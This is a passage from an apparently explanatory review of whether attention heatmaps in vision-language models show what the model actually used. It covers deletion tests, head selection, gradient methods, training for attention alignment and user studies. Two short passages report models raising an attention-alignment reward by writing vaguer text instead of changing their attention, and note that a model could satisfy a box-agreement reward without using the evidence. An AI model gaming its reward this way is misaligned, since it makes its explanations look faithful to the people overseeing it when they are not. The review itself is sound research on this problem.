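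The studies with conflicting results also used very different attention maps. *AnswerMap* takes its maps from one layer or from rollout, without using the generated answer. Hutchinson and colleagues and Park and colleagues both sum attention from the answer's tokens over many layers. A layer dominated by visual attention sinks can ruin the maps in *AnswerMap*, but in the summed maps other layers may compensate for it.

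Rollout shows how unstable the ranking of these maps can be. For Qwen3-VL-4B, deleting the regions rollout highlighted changed only half as many TextVQA answers as deleting those highlighted by the single best layer. But *Saliency-R1* (2026) tested rollout on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with captions instead of short answers, and found it much better than raw attention.

In that paper, the researchers measure the likelihood that the model assigns to its original caption, on a scale where a blank image scores 0 and the intact image scores 100. The deletion test removes the pixels that are brightest on the map, so a good map gives a low score. The insertion test adds only those pixels to a blank image, so a good map gives a high score. The table shows the results for 30% of the pixels on COCO photographs.

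| Map | After deletion | After insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 73.5 | 16.0 |
| Attention rollout | 58.5 | 38.4 |
| ATTN-LRP (passes the output score back through the network) | 52.9 | 45.7 |
| TAM (uses the last layer's image vectors) | 73.3 | 45.2 |
| The paper's own map | 50.3 | 45.2 |

The table has no row for random pixels, so it ranks the maps but doesn't establish that raw attention is better than chance. It does show that two maps made from the same model's attention weights can have very different deletion scores, so a bad result for one map doesn't mean that attention in general does badly.

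The result also depends on how much of the image is deleted. In the grey-cell test, the researchers removed 12.5% of the image, while Park and colleagues masked half of it or more. Suppose the map's five highest-ranked cells contain sinks and the next three contain the bananas. Deleting the top eight cells removes the bananas, but deleting the top five removes only background. If the bananas fill six cells, deleting the top eight leaves half of them visible. When half the image is deleted, neither the sinks nor the map's precision matters much. The small deletion is therefore the relevant test for a user who looks at only the few brightest patches.

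A change in the answer is also a crude measure. Lan and colleagues tracked the model's preference for "yes" over "no",

$$\Delta = \log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$$

and found that it fell whenever they removed or replaced the object, although it often stayed positive. If the probability of "yes" drops from 0.99 to 0.70, Δ falls from 4.6 to 0.8, but the answer is still "yes". A test that counts changed answers would record nothing. A test that measures confidence, as Park and colleagues' does, would record a large effect. Neither is wrong, but the first is closer to what a user sees.

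By contrast, a shaky answer can change even when the deleted region is chosen at random, so some changes show only that the model was unsure. In another experiment in *AnswerMap*, deleting a random region changed Qwen3-VL-4B's answer in 1.4% of the cases where it had correctly said an object was present, and in 11.2% of the cases where it had hallucinated the object.

Training can change how much a model depends on the regions it attends to. In *NAS-PO* (2026), removing the most attended 15% of image patches changed answers more often than removing the least attended 15%. The gap was 0.31 after training aimed at attention and 0.13 after ordinary reinforcement learning.

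### What to put in the hole

Nobody can simply delete part of a photograph. Something has to take its place, and the replacement can affect the answer.

Painting over an object in a plain colour can leave information about it behind. When Lan and colleagues painted an object's exact outline black, its silhouette remained, and a black banana shape in a fruit bowl is fairly easy to identify. When they painted the whole box around the object black, they removed the silhouette and part of the surroundings, and the models answered "yes" less often. We can't tell how much of this difference came from losing the silhouette and how much from losing the surroundings.

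Painting over a region with a colour can also add false information, so *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (Jojic, Li and Zhou, 2026) avoids it. The paper also avoids blurring, because a blurred region may still be recognisable. In the grey-cell test, choosing grey or blur made little difference. Deleting the cells chosen by attention changed 18.8% of TextVQA answers with grey and 19.3% with blur, and the other methods' results were just as close. The grey paint therefore does not explain why attention did badly in that test.

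Some of these flips may still be misleading. Of the TextVQA answers that stayed the same when the researchers removed the entire image, 22.0% changed when they covered only the band map's region. Those answers can't have needed that region, at least not in the usual sense. A plausible explanation is that a partly hidden image can mislead a model more than no image. If grey cells hide half of a shop's name, the model may read the remaining letters as a different word, while with no image it would have guessed the famous name correctly. Random deletions changed only 2.4% of these answers, so the effect depends on which part of the image is hidden.

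Inpainting produces a more natural picture. Jojic and colleagues used the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 and had a VLM specify what should and shouldn't appear in each region to make the correct answer false, so the result is closer to a counterfactual image than to a deletion.

The generator can also introduce errors that change the model's answer. *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (2026) fed reconstructed photographs to a captioning model and found that small local flaws led to wrong objects and attributes in the captions, even when the picture looked coherent. Replacing random regions with the same generator would control for some of these errors, but not for those that are more common when it replaces a banana than when it replaces a piece of wall.

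Some researchers avoid the problem by removing image tokens inside the model or blocking attention to them. But Lan and colleagues point out that the vision encoder has already mixed information between patches by then, so the remaining tokens may still contain some of the removed content. They got similar results when they edited the photograph itself.

### Necessary regions and sufficient regions

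Deletion tests whether a region is necessary, meaning that the model would give a different answer without it. A region is sufficient if the model gives the same answer from that region alone. If an image shows two bunches of yellow bananas, either bunch is sufficient for answering "What colour are the bananas?", so neither is necessary. Answering "How many bunches are there?" requires both, so neither is sufficient on its own.

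A map that marks one of the bunches would fail a deletion test on the first question and pass it on the second. An insertion test would probably give the opposite results. In the table from *Saliency-R1*, the two tests also conflicted for the map called TAM, which was about as bad as raw attention after deletion but among the best after insertion.

Regions that are sufficient for a model to answer a question can be hard to find, because the model may need the surroundings to interpret them. *Composition, Not Conversation* reports that models reason differently from isolated regions than from a complete scene, even when the regions are the right ones. For example, a patch of yellow may be enough to answer the question about colour only if the rest of the photograph makes clear that the patch is a banana.

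The band map measures whether a band is enough for the model to recognise the thing in the query, which is a kind of sufficiency. The deletion test then checks whether the map's brightest cells are necessary. Measuring sufficiency may help the map find whole objects. Occlusion, by contrast, removes one cell at a time, so a cell containing half a banana scores zero if the model can rely on the other half.

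Redundancy of this sort may explain part of the disagreement about attention. *AnswerMap* cites Song and colleagues' *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous* (2026), which it summarizes as finding that attention's faithfulness varies from one input to the next, and that often no attended region is necessary on its own. Wahba and colleagues likewise write that studies have found attention identifies necessary regions in some settings but not in others. If that is right, an average over hundreds of questions does not distinguish cases where the map marks the wrong place from cases where it marks one of several places that would each have been enough for the answer.

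Jojic and colleagues' search gives an idea of how often a region is clearly necessary for the answer. They divided each image into objects, about seven on average, replaced them one at a time, and tested the results on two large Qwen models. For 2,019 of 5,000 questions, replacing the selected region lowered both models' confidence in the correct answer past a threshold. Some of the remaining 60% also have visual evidence, but the two models may have relied on different objects, or the evidence may not have been an object. The search also starts with single objects, so it would miss cases where either of two objects is enough to answer the question, such as two bunches of bananas.

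A deletion test finds the regions whose removal changes the model's answer, which may not be the regions a person would mark as necessary for answering the question. For example, if a model recognises a kitchen and guesses the rest, the regions that affect its answer could be in the opposite corner of the photograph from the box a person would draw.

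## Can choosing heads, using gradients or extra training make attention reliable?

Choosing heads, using gradients or extra training can make attention only partly reliable. Researchers have found small sets of heads that a model needs, combined attention with gradients, and trained models to attend to the evidence. Most of the resulting maps do better than plain attention on at least one test. However, several no longer show the model's own attention weights, and others rely on boxes drawn by people, which mark where a person would look and not necessarily what the model used.

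### A few heads that find the object

If averaging over 1,152 heads blurs the map, one remedy is to keep only the heads whose attention depends on the question. Kang and colleagues, who named visual attention sinks, proposed this in another 2025 paper, *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs a Few Attention Heads for Visual Grounding*. Grounding means finding the image region that a phrase refers to. The researchers ranked heads by how often their attention formed a compact patch across examples. This method doesn't need people to draw boxes around the correct regions, but compactness alone can't distinguish attention on a bunch of bananas from an attention sink.

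Kang and colleagues did not test whether the model needs these heads. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026; not the VAUQ team) tested this for heads selected differently. The researchers asked models for the coordinates of a described object and scored each head by how much attention the output tokens gave to the image tokens inside the object's annotated box. They then switched off the 20 heads with the highest average scores, which they call visual retrieval heads. The table shows how often the model's box still matched the annotated one on RefCOCO, a standard benchmark for this task.

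| Model | All heads active | 20 random heads off | 20 retrieval heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 86.1% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3% | 91.1% | 20.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6% | 92.5% | 8.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5% | 88.9% | 32.1% |

The models still wrote valid coordinates, but for the wrong place. Switching off the same 20 heads also lowered accuracy on questions about attributes such as colour by 18 to 26 percentage points, while switching off random heads lowered it by at most 1.2 points. Accuracy remained between 41% and 54%, so the models could answer many of these questions without the 20 heads.

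The choice of text token also mattered here, though not in every model. Park and colleagues scored the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B by attention from either the output or the prompt, then switched off the top 20 heads. Accuracy was 20% when they scored heads from the output and 51% when they scored them from the prompt. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the choice made almost no difference.

This is strong evidence that the heads are necessary, but weaker evidence that a heatmap drawn from them shows what the model used. The experiment sets a head's whole output to zero, including anything that came from the text, so it doesn't show that the model needed the bright region on the head's map. The task also favours attention that matches the boxes, because the box is the correct answer. A head that attends to the bananas is useful for locating them, but this doesn't show that the model uses that head when it answers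 "yellow" to a question about their colour.

### Choosing heads by their effect on a word

WISH, a method by Wahba and colleagues, selects heads without using boxes. For each word the model generates, WISH estimates how much the word's score would fall if one head could no longer attend to certain image tokens, an intervention called attention knockout. It computes the score from the vector at that head's layer, as if the network ended there.

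Running a separate knockout for every head and every word would take too long, so WISH uses a first-order Taylor approximation, which predicts the effect from the slope at the current weights. For a set of image tokens *R*, the predicted fall is

$$\Delta(R) \approx \frac{\sum_{j \in R} A_j \,(G_j - \bar{G})}{1 - \sum_{j \in R} A_j}$$

where $A_j$ is the head's attention weight on token *j*, $G_j$ is the gradient of the word's score with respect to that weight, and $\bar{G}$ is the attention-weighted average of the gradients. The denominator accounts for the softmax, which shares out the blocked weight among the remaining tokens.

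In the fruit bowl example with one head and one layer, the gradients are the values for "yellow": 0.1 for the bananas, 3 for the bowl and −1 for the table. Their weighted average is 0.71. For the bowl, the formula gives 0.245 × (3 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.245) ≈ 0.74. The score fell by exactly this amount, from 0.71 to −0.03, when we removed the bowl earlier. In a real model the formula is approximate, but it ranked heads almost the same way as actual knockouts did, with a median correlation of at least 0.999 in all six models tested.

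WISH scores each head using only the tokens whose removal should lower the score of the word being explained. It then ranks the heads by score and keeps those before the scores level off. For the word "sheep" in one LLaVA-1.5 caption, it kept 71 of 1,024 heads.

To test the selection, Wahba and colleagues blocked the chosen heads from attending to the whole image and measured the word's final probability. On COCO photographs, the log-probability fell by 0.53 to 1.75, depending on the model, equivalent to the word keeping between 59% and 17% of its original probability. Blocking random sets of the same number of heads changed the log-probability by at most 0.04.

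They also chose heads by agreement with human outlines of the object, in one case by how much attention fell inside the outline. On average, these heads had at most 37% of the effect of the WISH heads. This is the most direct evidence on whether heads that agree with people are a better guide to the model, and it suggests that choosing them mostly makes the explanation more plausible.

The comparison favours WISH because WISH picks heads by predicted knockout effect and is then judged by knockout effect. The result also seems to conflict with the large losses in the retrieval-head experiment, where choosing heads by their agreement with boxes worked very well. But that experiment removed the heads' entire output and mainly tested the ability to locate things. A model may not need the exact outline of a sheep to write "sheep" in a caption, and the words already written may help.

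Selecting heads also improves the finished heatmap. On PASCAL VOC, another photo collection, Wahba and colleagues deleted the highlighted regions and measured how much less likely the word became. The score was 2.21 for maps from the selected heads, 1.76 for maps from all heads with a positive score, and 1.05 for maps from random heads. The advantage over plain attention was smaller for visual question answering. On VQAv2, WISH beat a plain attention map in five of six models, but often narrowly, as with 0.92 to 0.80 in Qwen3-VL-8B and 1.11 to 1.09 in GLM-4.6V-Flash.

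WISH uses attention weights to help choose the heads, but its heatmap shows positive gradients, smoothed and combined across those heads. In the fruit bowl example, the map would give the bowl 3, the bananas 0.1 and the table nothing. A reflection in the corner with a value of 5 and an attention weight of 0.001 would be the brightest region, although it contributed almost nothing to the score. The map shows where more attention from these heads would have raised the word's score, which is not the same as showing which regions produced the word.

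### Weighting attention by gradients

Other methods keep the weights and multiply them by the gradients. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) proposed the best-known version in *Generic Attention-Model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. For each layer, they compute

$$\bar{A} = \operatorname{mean}_h \Big( \big( \nabla A^{(h)} \odot A^{(h)} \big)^{+} \Big)$$

where $A^{(h)}$ is the attention matrix of head *h*, $\nabla A^{(h)}$ is the gradient of the chosen answer's score with respect to those weights, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and the plus sign replaces negative results with zero. They then trace the result back through the layers. A relevance matrix *R* starts as the identity matrix, and each layer updates it:

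$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A} R$$

This combines the idea behind rollout with information about the answer. For "yellow", the products in the fruit bowl are 0.07, 0.73 and −0.09, so the bowl is bright and the table is dark. For "green", the gradients and the map would be different. The result is still partly a map of the model's attention, but it is more useful than a plain attention map because it shows which attention supported the answer. Methods of this kind also made far fewer errors than raw attention in Liu and colleagues' test of whether the top-ranked input supports the answer.

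Discarding negative products hides evidence against the answer, so the greenish banana would be dark even if it almost changed a "yes" to a "no". It also stops opposing heads from cancelling out. In the earlier example, where two heads give the bananas the same weight but opposite values, the products are 1.2 and −1.2. The method turns the second into zero and averages the results to get 0.6, although the bananas had no net effect.

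### Does the gradient help?

Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, compared eight explanation methods, including this one and rollout without gradients. They were dissatisfied with ordinary deletion tests because a model that can answer from the question alone makes even a perfect image map look useless. Their own measure, synergistic faithfulness, removes the top-ranked parts of the image and the question, first separately and then together. For a given share of removed parts, the deletion score is

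$$\text{syn} = f(\text{both removed}) - f(\text{image parts removed}) - f(\text{words removed}) + f(\text{intact})$$

where *f* is the model's confidence in its answer. A similar score covers adding the parts to an empty input, and the final measure averages both over different shares.

Suppose a perfect explanation marks the right object and the right word for two questions about colour. The model needs both to tell the colour of a cup, but either is enough for bananas, because it can see that the fruit is yellow or guess "yellow" from the word "bananas".

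| Confidence in the answer | Cup: needs both | Bananas: either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Object removed from the image | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Word removed from the question | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Both removed | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Synergy score | 0.6 | −0.6 |

The formula rewards the explanation for the cup but penalises the one for the bananas. For the bananas, an explanation that marked only irrelevant parts would score higher, at 0. The measure therefore doesn't solve the problem of redundancy in general. It tests whether a method finds words and regions that the model needs together. Ky and colleagues reduced the problem by using benchmarks designed to make guessing from the text difficult.

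The table shows the average scores over three benchmarks and three VLMs.

| Method | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | Passes the output score back through the network | 0.102 |
| Rollout | Combines attention across layers | 0.101 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | Weights attention by gradients | 0.099 |
| Input × gradient | Gradients | 0.090 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 0.089 |
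| Grad-CAM | Gradients and activations | 0.084 |
| TAM | Activation maps designed for VLMs | 0.081 |
| LLaVA-CAM | Activation maps designed for VLMs | 0.081 |
| Random | | 0.073 |

The three methods adapted from earlier work on attention scored higher than the two designed for VLMs. Ky and colleagues think the newer methods work too much like object detectors, producing convincing maps that show little about how the model combined image and text. Rollout did as well as the gradient-weighted method, so the gradient added nothing by this measure. The differences are also small. The best method scored only 0.029 above random, while the standard deviation across questions was 0.10 or more.

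These results don't show that any of the image heatmaps is good enough for users. The measure scores an image heatmap together with a ranking of the question's words, and the methods tested didn't include plain attention. In the same experiments, the methods' ranking on image deletions and insertions was unrelated to their ranking on text deletions and insertions (τ = −0.06).

### Adding a component that looks

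Developers can also change the model. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* adds a small network called the visual grounder to Qwen3-VL-8B. The language model generates text stating what to check, and the grounder uses its own attention layers to search the image based on this text. The grounder then returns 32 vectors, which the language model takes as input before it continues.

The grounder's map did well in the deletion test described earlier. Masking the regions it attended to cut accuracy on V\* Bench to 36.5%, about what guessing would achieve, while masking random regions cut it only to 77.7%. However, masking part of the image hides it from the whole model, not just from the grounder. Because V\* Bench is about small objects in large photographs, any map that found the object would do well in this test, even if the language model ignored the grounder's vectors.

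During training, the grounder also received an extra reward for correct answers when its attention resembled a map from SigLIP, a separate vision model. Without this reward, accuracy on V\* fell by only 1.2 points. The masking experiment tested only the full system, so we can't tell whether imitating SigLIP's map made the grounder's attention map more faithful.

The man's relative could reasonably use such a map to check whether the system had found the bananas. But the map shows the attention of a component added to a retrained model, not the attention of the original model's 1,152 heads.

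### Rewarding agreement with human boxes

*Saliency-R1* keeps the usual architecture and rewards the model for using the regions that people marked. Its map adds up each image token's direct contribution to a word's score over all heads and layers, like the contribution column for the fruit bowl. Negative totals are discarded only after this sum, so opposing contributions from different heads cancel. The map leaves out information that reaches the answer indirectly, through other tokens. For models that reason before answering, however, a further step traces attention through the reasoning text.

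During reinforcement learning, the model received one reward for a correct answer, one for the right format, and one equal to the share of the map inside the human box. The table compares versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions held out from training.

| Version | Share of map in box | Brightest point in box |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.3% | 24.5% |
| Trained on worked examples | 23.7% | 29.0% |
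| Also reinforcement learning, without the map reward | 25.3% | 32.6% |
| Also reinforcement learning, with the map reward | 30.1% | 38.6% |

More than half of the increase in the first column came from training without the map reward. Even with the reward, the brightest point was outside the box for 61% of the questions. The map reward improved answers modestly, adding 1.5 points to the average over nine benchmarks.

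These figures measure plausibility. The good deletion results for this type of map, described in the previous section, came from the untrained 3B model, so they don't show that the trained 7B model's maps are faithful. Once a developer rewards a model for agreeing with human boxes, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that the map is right. A model could raise its reward by sending more signal from the bananas while still getting "yellow" from the question. The improved accuracy suggests that training did more than change the maps, but only a deletion test on the trained model could rule out this problem.

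### When the text changes instead of the attention

Berger and colleagues chose a different target for their method, Self-Saliency. Human boxes assume that there is one correct way to reason about an image, so they rewarded Qwen3-VL-8B for attending to whatever its own reasoning mentioned. An object detector located the things named in each step *s*. The reward was based on

$$\phi(s) = \frac{\text{average attention per patch in the located region}}{\text{highest attention on any patch}}$$

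measured in two heads of layer 22. They chose these two because a high score in them went together with correct answers more than in any other head.

A model can raise this score in two ways. It can attend more to what it writes about, such as the bananas, or it can change what it writes about, choosing something its heads already attend to or a larger area that is easier to match. To separate these effects, Berger and colleagues gave the models from before and after the training the same 200 pieces of reasoning and measured their attention.

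In the two rewarded heads, the share of image attention on the mentioned regions was 0.462 both before and after training. Averaged over all heads in the layer, it rose from 0.612 to 0.621, a statistically significant but tiny increase. The text changed much more, with responses becoming about a third shorter and their steps referring to larger regions.

The training improved the answers slightly. The average over 25 benchmarks was 64.3, compared with 63.5 for the same training without the attention reward and 63.4 when the reward was for attending to a fixed rectangle in the centre. But the text and map may agree better because the model has learned to produce vaguer sentences, such as "there is fruit on the table" instead of "the bananas are yellow", rather than because its attention has shifted to what the text describes. The vaguer text is more honest in one sense, since it fits the attention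 better, but it doesn't help the relative decide whether to trust "yellow", even with a matching heatmap.

### The rival methods have faults too

These results don't show that developers can simply replace attention with a better-established method. AttnLRP, which came first in the comparison of eight, is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). "Relevance" here means an input's share of the output score. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that AttnLRP's rule for multiplication can give different explanations for networks that compute the same thing.

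In their example, the network multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. The rule splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors, so the relevance each number gets depends on which pair the network multiplies first.

| Order of multiplication | Relevance of 2 | Relevance of 3 | Relevance of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Setting any of the three numbers to zero turns the 24 into zero, so by leave-one-out they are equally important in both networks. Ordinary attention has a softmax between its multiplications, so a developer can't regroup them as simply. You et al. therefore confirmed the effect in small image classifiers without a softmax.

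In BERT, an older variant, CP-LRP, agreed better with leave-one-out scores than AttnLRP did. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as fixed and passes relevance only through the value vectors. But AttnLRP does better on insertion and deletion tests, so which variant looks more faithful depends on the test. Redundancy also makes leave-one-out an imperfect standard.

A broader problem affects methods such as LIME, which score each part of the input and assume that the scores add up. In *Attention Mechanisms Don’t Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2025) prove that transformers' structure prevents them from representing such additive models. They propose a replacement, SLALOM, designed to fit the way transformers combine their inputs.

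In the earlier example with two bunches of bananas, the score for "yellow" was 1.8 with both bunches, 1.64 with one and 0 with neither. An additive explanation must give each bunch a score of 0.16 to predict the effect of removing one, but the two scores must add up to 1.8 to predict the effect of removing both. No heatmap with one fixed number per region can predict both effects by adding up its numbers, whether they come from attention, gradients or covering each region in turn.

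## Do attention maps help people judge when a model will be right?

On their own, attention maps seem to help people very little in judging when a model will be right. A map helps only if it looks different when the model is right from when it is wrong, and if people interpret the difference correctly. Even a faithful map can look the same in both cases. If a model always uses the bananas to answer the question about their colour, but sometimes mistakes greenish bananas for yellow ones, a faithful map highlights the bananas every time and doesn't help the man's relative tell which answers to believe.

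### Sharp maps and correct answers

Mann and colleagues tested the common assumption that a model with tightly focused attention is more likely to be right. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and a pool of 3,090 items: 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph, 2,000 questions about counting and spatial relations, and 90 open-ended prompts. For each layer, they averaged the attention over all heads and answer tokens and rescaled it so that the shares of the image patches added up to 1. They then computed the map's entropy,

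$$H = -\sum_s m_s \log m_s$$

where $m_s$ is the share of patch *s*. The entropy is 0 if one patch has all the attention, 1.39 if four patches have a quarter each, and 6.36 if all 576 of LLaVA's patches have the same share. They also counted the separate clusters of highly attended patches.

Neither the number of clusters nor the entropy predicted whether the answer was correct. Their correlations with correctness were 0.001 and −0.012, with 95% confidence intervals from about −0.05 to 0.04. Any real effect would be far too small to help a user.

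This doesn't conflict with the masking result mentioned earlier, a loss of 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma, because the two results come from different comparisons. The masking test compares the same questions with and without the attended patches, while the correlation compares different questions with the whole image visible. Suppose a model sees 100 photographs of bananas, highlights the fruit equally sharply in all of them, and gets the colour right in 80. If hiding the fruit lowers this to 70, the attended patches mattered. But the maps for the 80 correct answers still look just like the maps for the 20 wrong ones. (Mann and colleagues report no random control for the masking.)

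Many errors seem to arise after the model has attended to the right place. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, a companion paper by Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), describes a photograph of a dog on a surfboard, wearing a clearly visible red collar. PaliGemma's attention formed a single tight cluster, with entropy among the lowest 15% in the dataset, but the model answered that the dog was not wearing a collar. In another case, LLaVA's attention formed three clusters in a picture of three baseball players, but the model answered "four" with a probability of 92%. A model can also answer correctly with scattered attention when a question concerns the whole scene, such as "Is this a rainy day?"

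These measures describe only the shape of a map. A map with one bright spot on a visual attention sink would count as perfectly sharp, so the near-zero correlation doesn't show whether attention to the *right* region predicts a correct answer. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) tested this on TextVQA by measuring attention inside the annotated region. In all four models, that attention was similarly strong whether the answer was right or wrong. *The Evidence Anchoring Boundary* (2026) used 300 examples for each of four models to compare attention to an object when the model correctly said it was present and when the model missed it. It found no stable rule for using the maps to decide which answers to correct.

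However, *Exploring Implicit Visual Misunderstandings in Multimodal Large Language Models through Attention Analysis* (2025) reports that a measure of attention accuracy agrees with established hallucination benchmarks when used to compare models. This could help a developer choose between two models, but it doesn't help a user who has one model and wants to know whether a particular answer is right.

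### A signal that people can't see

Attention maps do contain some information about whether an answer is correct. Mann and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict whether LLaVA's answer was right from the maps of all 32 layers, which amount to 18,432 numbers per answer. The table compares this predictor with other signals on the yes-or-no questions. AUROC is given here on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is chance.

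| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the attention map | 0.504 |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.541 |
| Network trained on attention from all layers | 0.725 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.784 |
| Classifier trained on the vectors of the best layer | 0.956 |

The trained network did much better than chance, but it used 18,432 numbers, far more than a person can read off a heatmap. When Mann and colleagues reduced the attention to 11 summary features, a classifier trained on those features was right only 52% to 55% of the time.

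The last row suggests that a warning based on the model's internal vectors would be far more useful than a heatmap, but this advantage depends on the task and the model. For PaliGemma on VQAv2, the companion paper reports an AUROC of 0.892 for the model's plain confidence and 0.795 for the classifier. Agreement among repeated answers is slower to compute but easier for a user to understand. When all ten sampled answers agreed, they were correct about 91% of the time.

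### Attending to the evidence and still answering wrongly

*Seeing but Not Believing* examined wrong answers to the VisualCoT questions more closely. Even when the model answered incorrectly, its deeper layers gave the annotated evidence much more attention than the rest of the image. In one example, the model seems to have connected the brand name "Logitech" with the words "nano receiver", probably because they often occur together in its training text.

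If the model attends to the evidence but doesn't make good use of it, making the evidence more prominent might help. The paper's method first finds the 10% of layers whose attention best matches human boxes on 100 examples. For a new question, it averages the attention in those layers, replaces isolated bright patches with the average of their neighbours, and smooths the result. It then darkens the rest of the photograph and asks the question again. A pixel's new brightness is

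$$I' = \big(\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,e\big)\, I$$

where *I* is its original brightness, *e* is its value on the map and α is 0.5. A pixel with a map value of 1 stays as it was, and one with a value of 0 becomes half as bright.

The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over four sets of questions about text in images.

| Model | Source of the attention map | Original image | Highlighted image |
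|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.5% | 49.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.4% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Itself | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Itself | 69.3% | 75.8% |
| Gemma3-4B | Itself | 56.6% | 61.2% |
| Gemma3-27B | Itself | 69.3% | 75.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.3% | 83.2% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.3% | 82.9% |

The average gain was 5.67 points, or 6.83 on a second measure that gives credit for partly correct answers. Half of the models, including the one with the largest gain, used a different model's map because extracting their own attention took too much memory. Their gains can't show that they had attended to evidence they then failed to use. But the four models that used their own maps gained about 5.5 points on average, so the effect doesn't depend on using another model's attention.

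A more serious problem is that the researchers also changed the prompt. For the highlighted images, they added an instruction to use only words from the picture, especially from the highlighted region. That instruction alone could easily raise the number of exact matches. The researchers also didn't test images with a random region highlighted.

More attention to the evidence doesn't correct every error either. *InCue* (2026) describes a method that steers attention towards the target and gives three reasons why the answer can still be wrong. The target may be so small that the visual tokens don't preserve the detail. The model may rely on what is usually true, for example that fire hydrants are red and tablecloths are white. Or its initial confidence in the wrong answer may be so high that the correct one becomes more likely but still ranks lower. The yellow bananas are an example of the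 second problem, and a better heatmap would make that error more convincing.

### Familiarity helped, explanations did not

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) recruited 280 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to predict the behavior of a 2016 VQA model that chose among 1,000 possible answers. Each worker saw one question, such as "Is it raining?" or "What color is the umbrella?", with 100 images. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer.

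Workers trained on the first 50 images and were tested on the last 50. Some got feedback after every training image showing how the model had done. The table shows accuracy on the test images. The simple strategy is to say "correct" every time in the first task and to choose the model's most common answer to that question in the second.

| Prediction | Simple strategy | No feedback | Feedback in training |
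|---|---|---|---|
| Will the answer be correct? | 58.3% | 62.7% | 75.8% |
| What will the answer be? | 31.4% | 21.3% | 51.1% |

Fifty examples were enough to make a large difference. Workers learned, for instance, that the model usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed, and that it was bad at detailed counting.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues then added one of three explanations: an attention map over the image and the words of the question, a Grad-CAM heatmap based on gradients, or bars showing the model's confidence in its top five answers without naming them. Some workers saw the explanation in both training and the test, and others saw it only in training. Both groups got feedback during training. A third group saw the explanation only in the test and got no feedback. None of these combinations made a statistically significant difference.

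This is good evidence against a large benefit, but not against a small one, since the 280 workers were spread thinly over the tasks, questions and conditions. Someone who sees the same question 50 times, as in this design, can also learn the model's habits much faster than a user whose questions vary. Still, later experiments with edited images use the same idea of learning from the model's behaviour, including one from 2021 that used attention to place the edits.

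The heatmaps did contain some useful information. A neural network predicted the model's failures with 65% accuracy from the question and ordinary image features, and with 73% accuracy when Grad-CAM maps replaced the image features. People apparently couldn't extract this information. Chandrasekaran and colleagues mention that when they tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

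### Two studies with better results

Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, found a benefit in a similar task. They divided 90 participants into six groups of 15. One group saw only the image and question before predicting whether the model would be right. The others also saw attention maps, outlines of whole objects, boxes combined with text and a diagram of the scene, or all of these. Participants in one group could redraw the attention map and see how the answer changed. After every prediction, everyone saw the correct answer and the model's top five answers.

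Every group with explanations predicted more accurately than the control group. The improvement was statistically significant when the model was wrong (p < 0.0001), but not when it was right (p = 0.061). The evidence is probably weaker than these p-values suggest, because a chi-squared test on individual predictions treats them as independent, and the 90 participants made more than 10,000 predictions between them. Some of the explanations also used boxes and descriptions written by people, so any benefit in those groups can't be attributed to the attention map alone.

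The participants' ratings suggest a risk of over-trust. People who rated an explanation as more helpful made better predictions when the model was right but worse ones when it was wrong. We would expect this if people call an explanation helpful when it persuades them that the model will be right. Participants who could redraw the map were also more confident than those in the other explanation groups, but less accurate on average.

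In *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020) asked participants to make a more general judgement by ranking four types of question (about actions, attributes, objects and counting) by how well a model handled them. For each of two models, ten people saw its answers and probabilities, and ten others also saw its attention maps. Everyone went through 100 examples. A correlation of 1 means that the participants' ranking matched the model's actual accuracies.

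| Model | Answers only | Answers and attention maps | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVQA (older design) | 0.757 | 0.805 | 0.07 |
| SOBERT (transformer) | 0.611 | 0.921 | < 0.001 |

The second result is weaker than it looks because it comes from 20 people ranking four categories. SOBERT did almost equally well on two of them, answering 88.4% of the action questions and 86.6% of the attribute questions correctly. Reversing those two would lower a person's correlation considerably, even though the mistake is nearly meaningless. Knowing that a model is bad at counting is useful, but the relative can't tell from that whether this particular count is wrong.

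### Relevant maps and error maps

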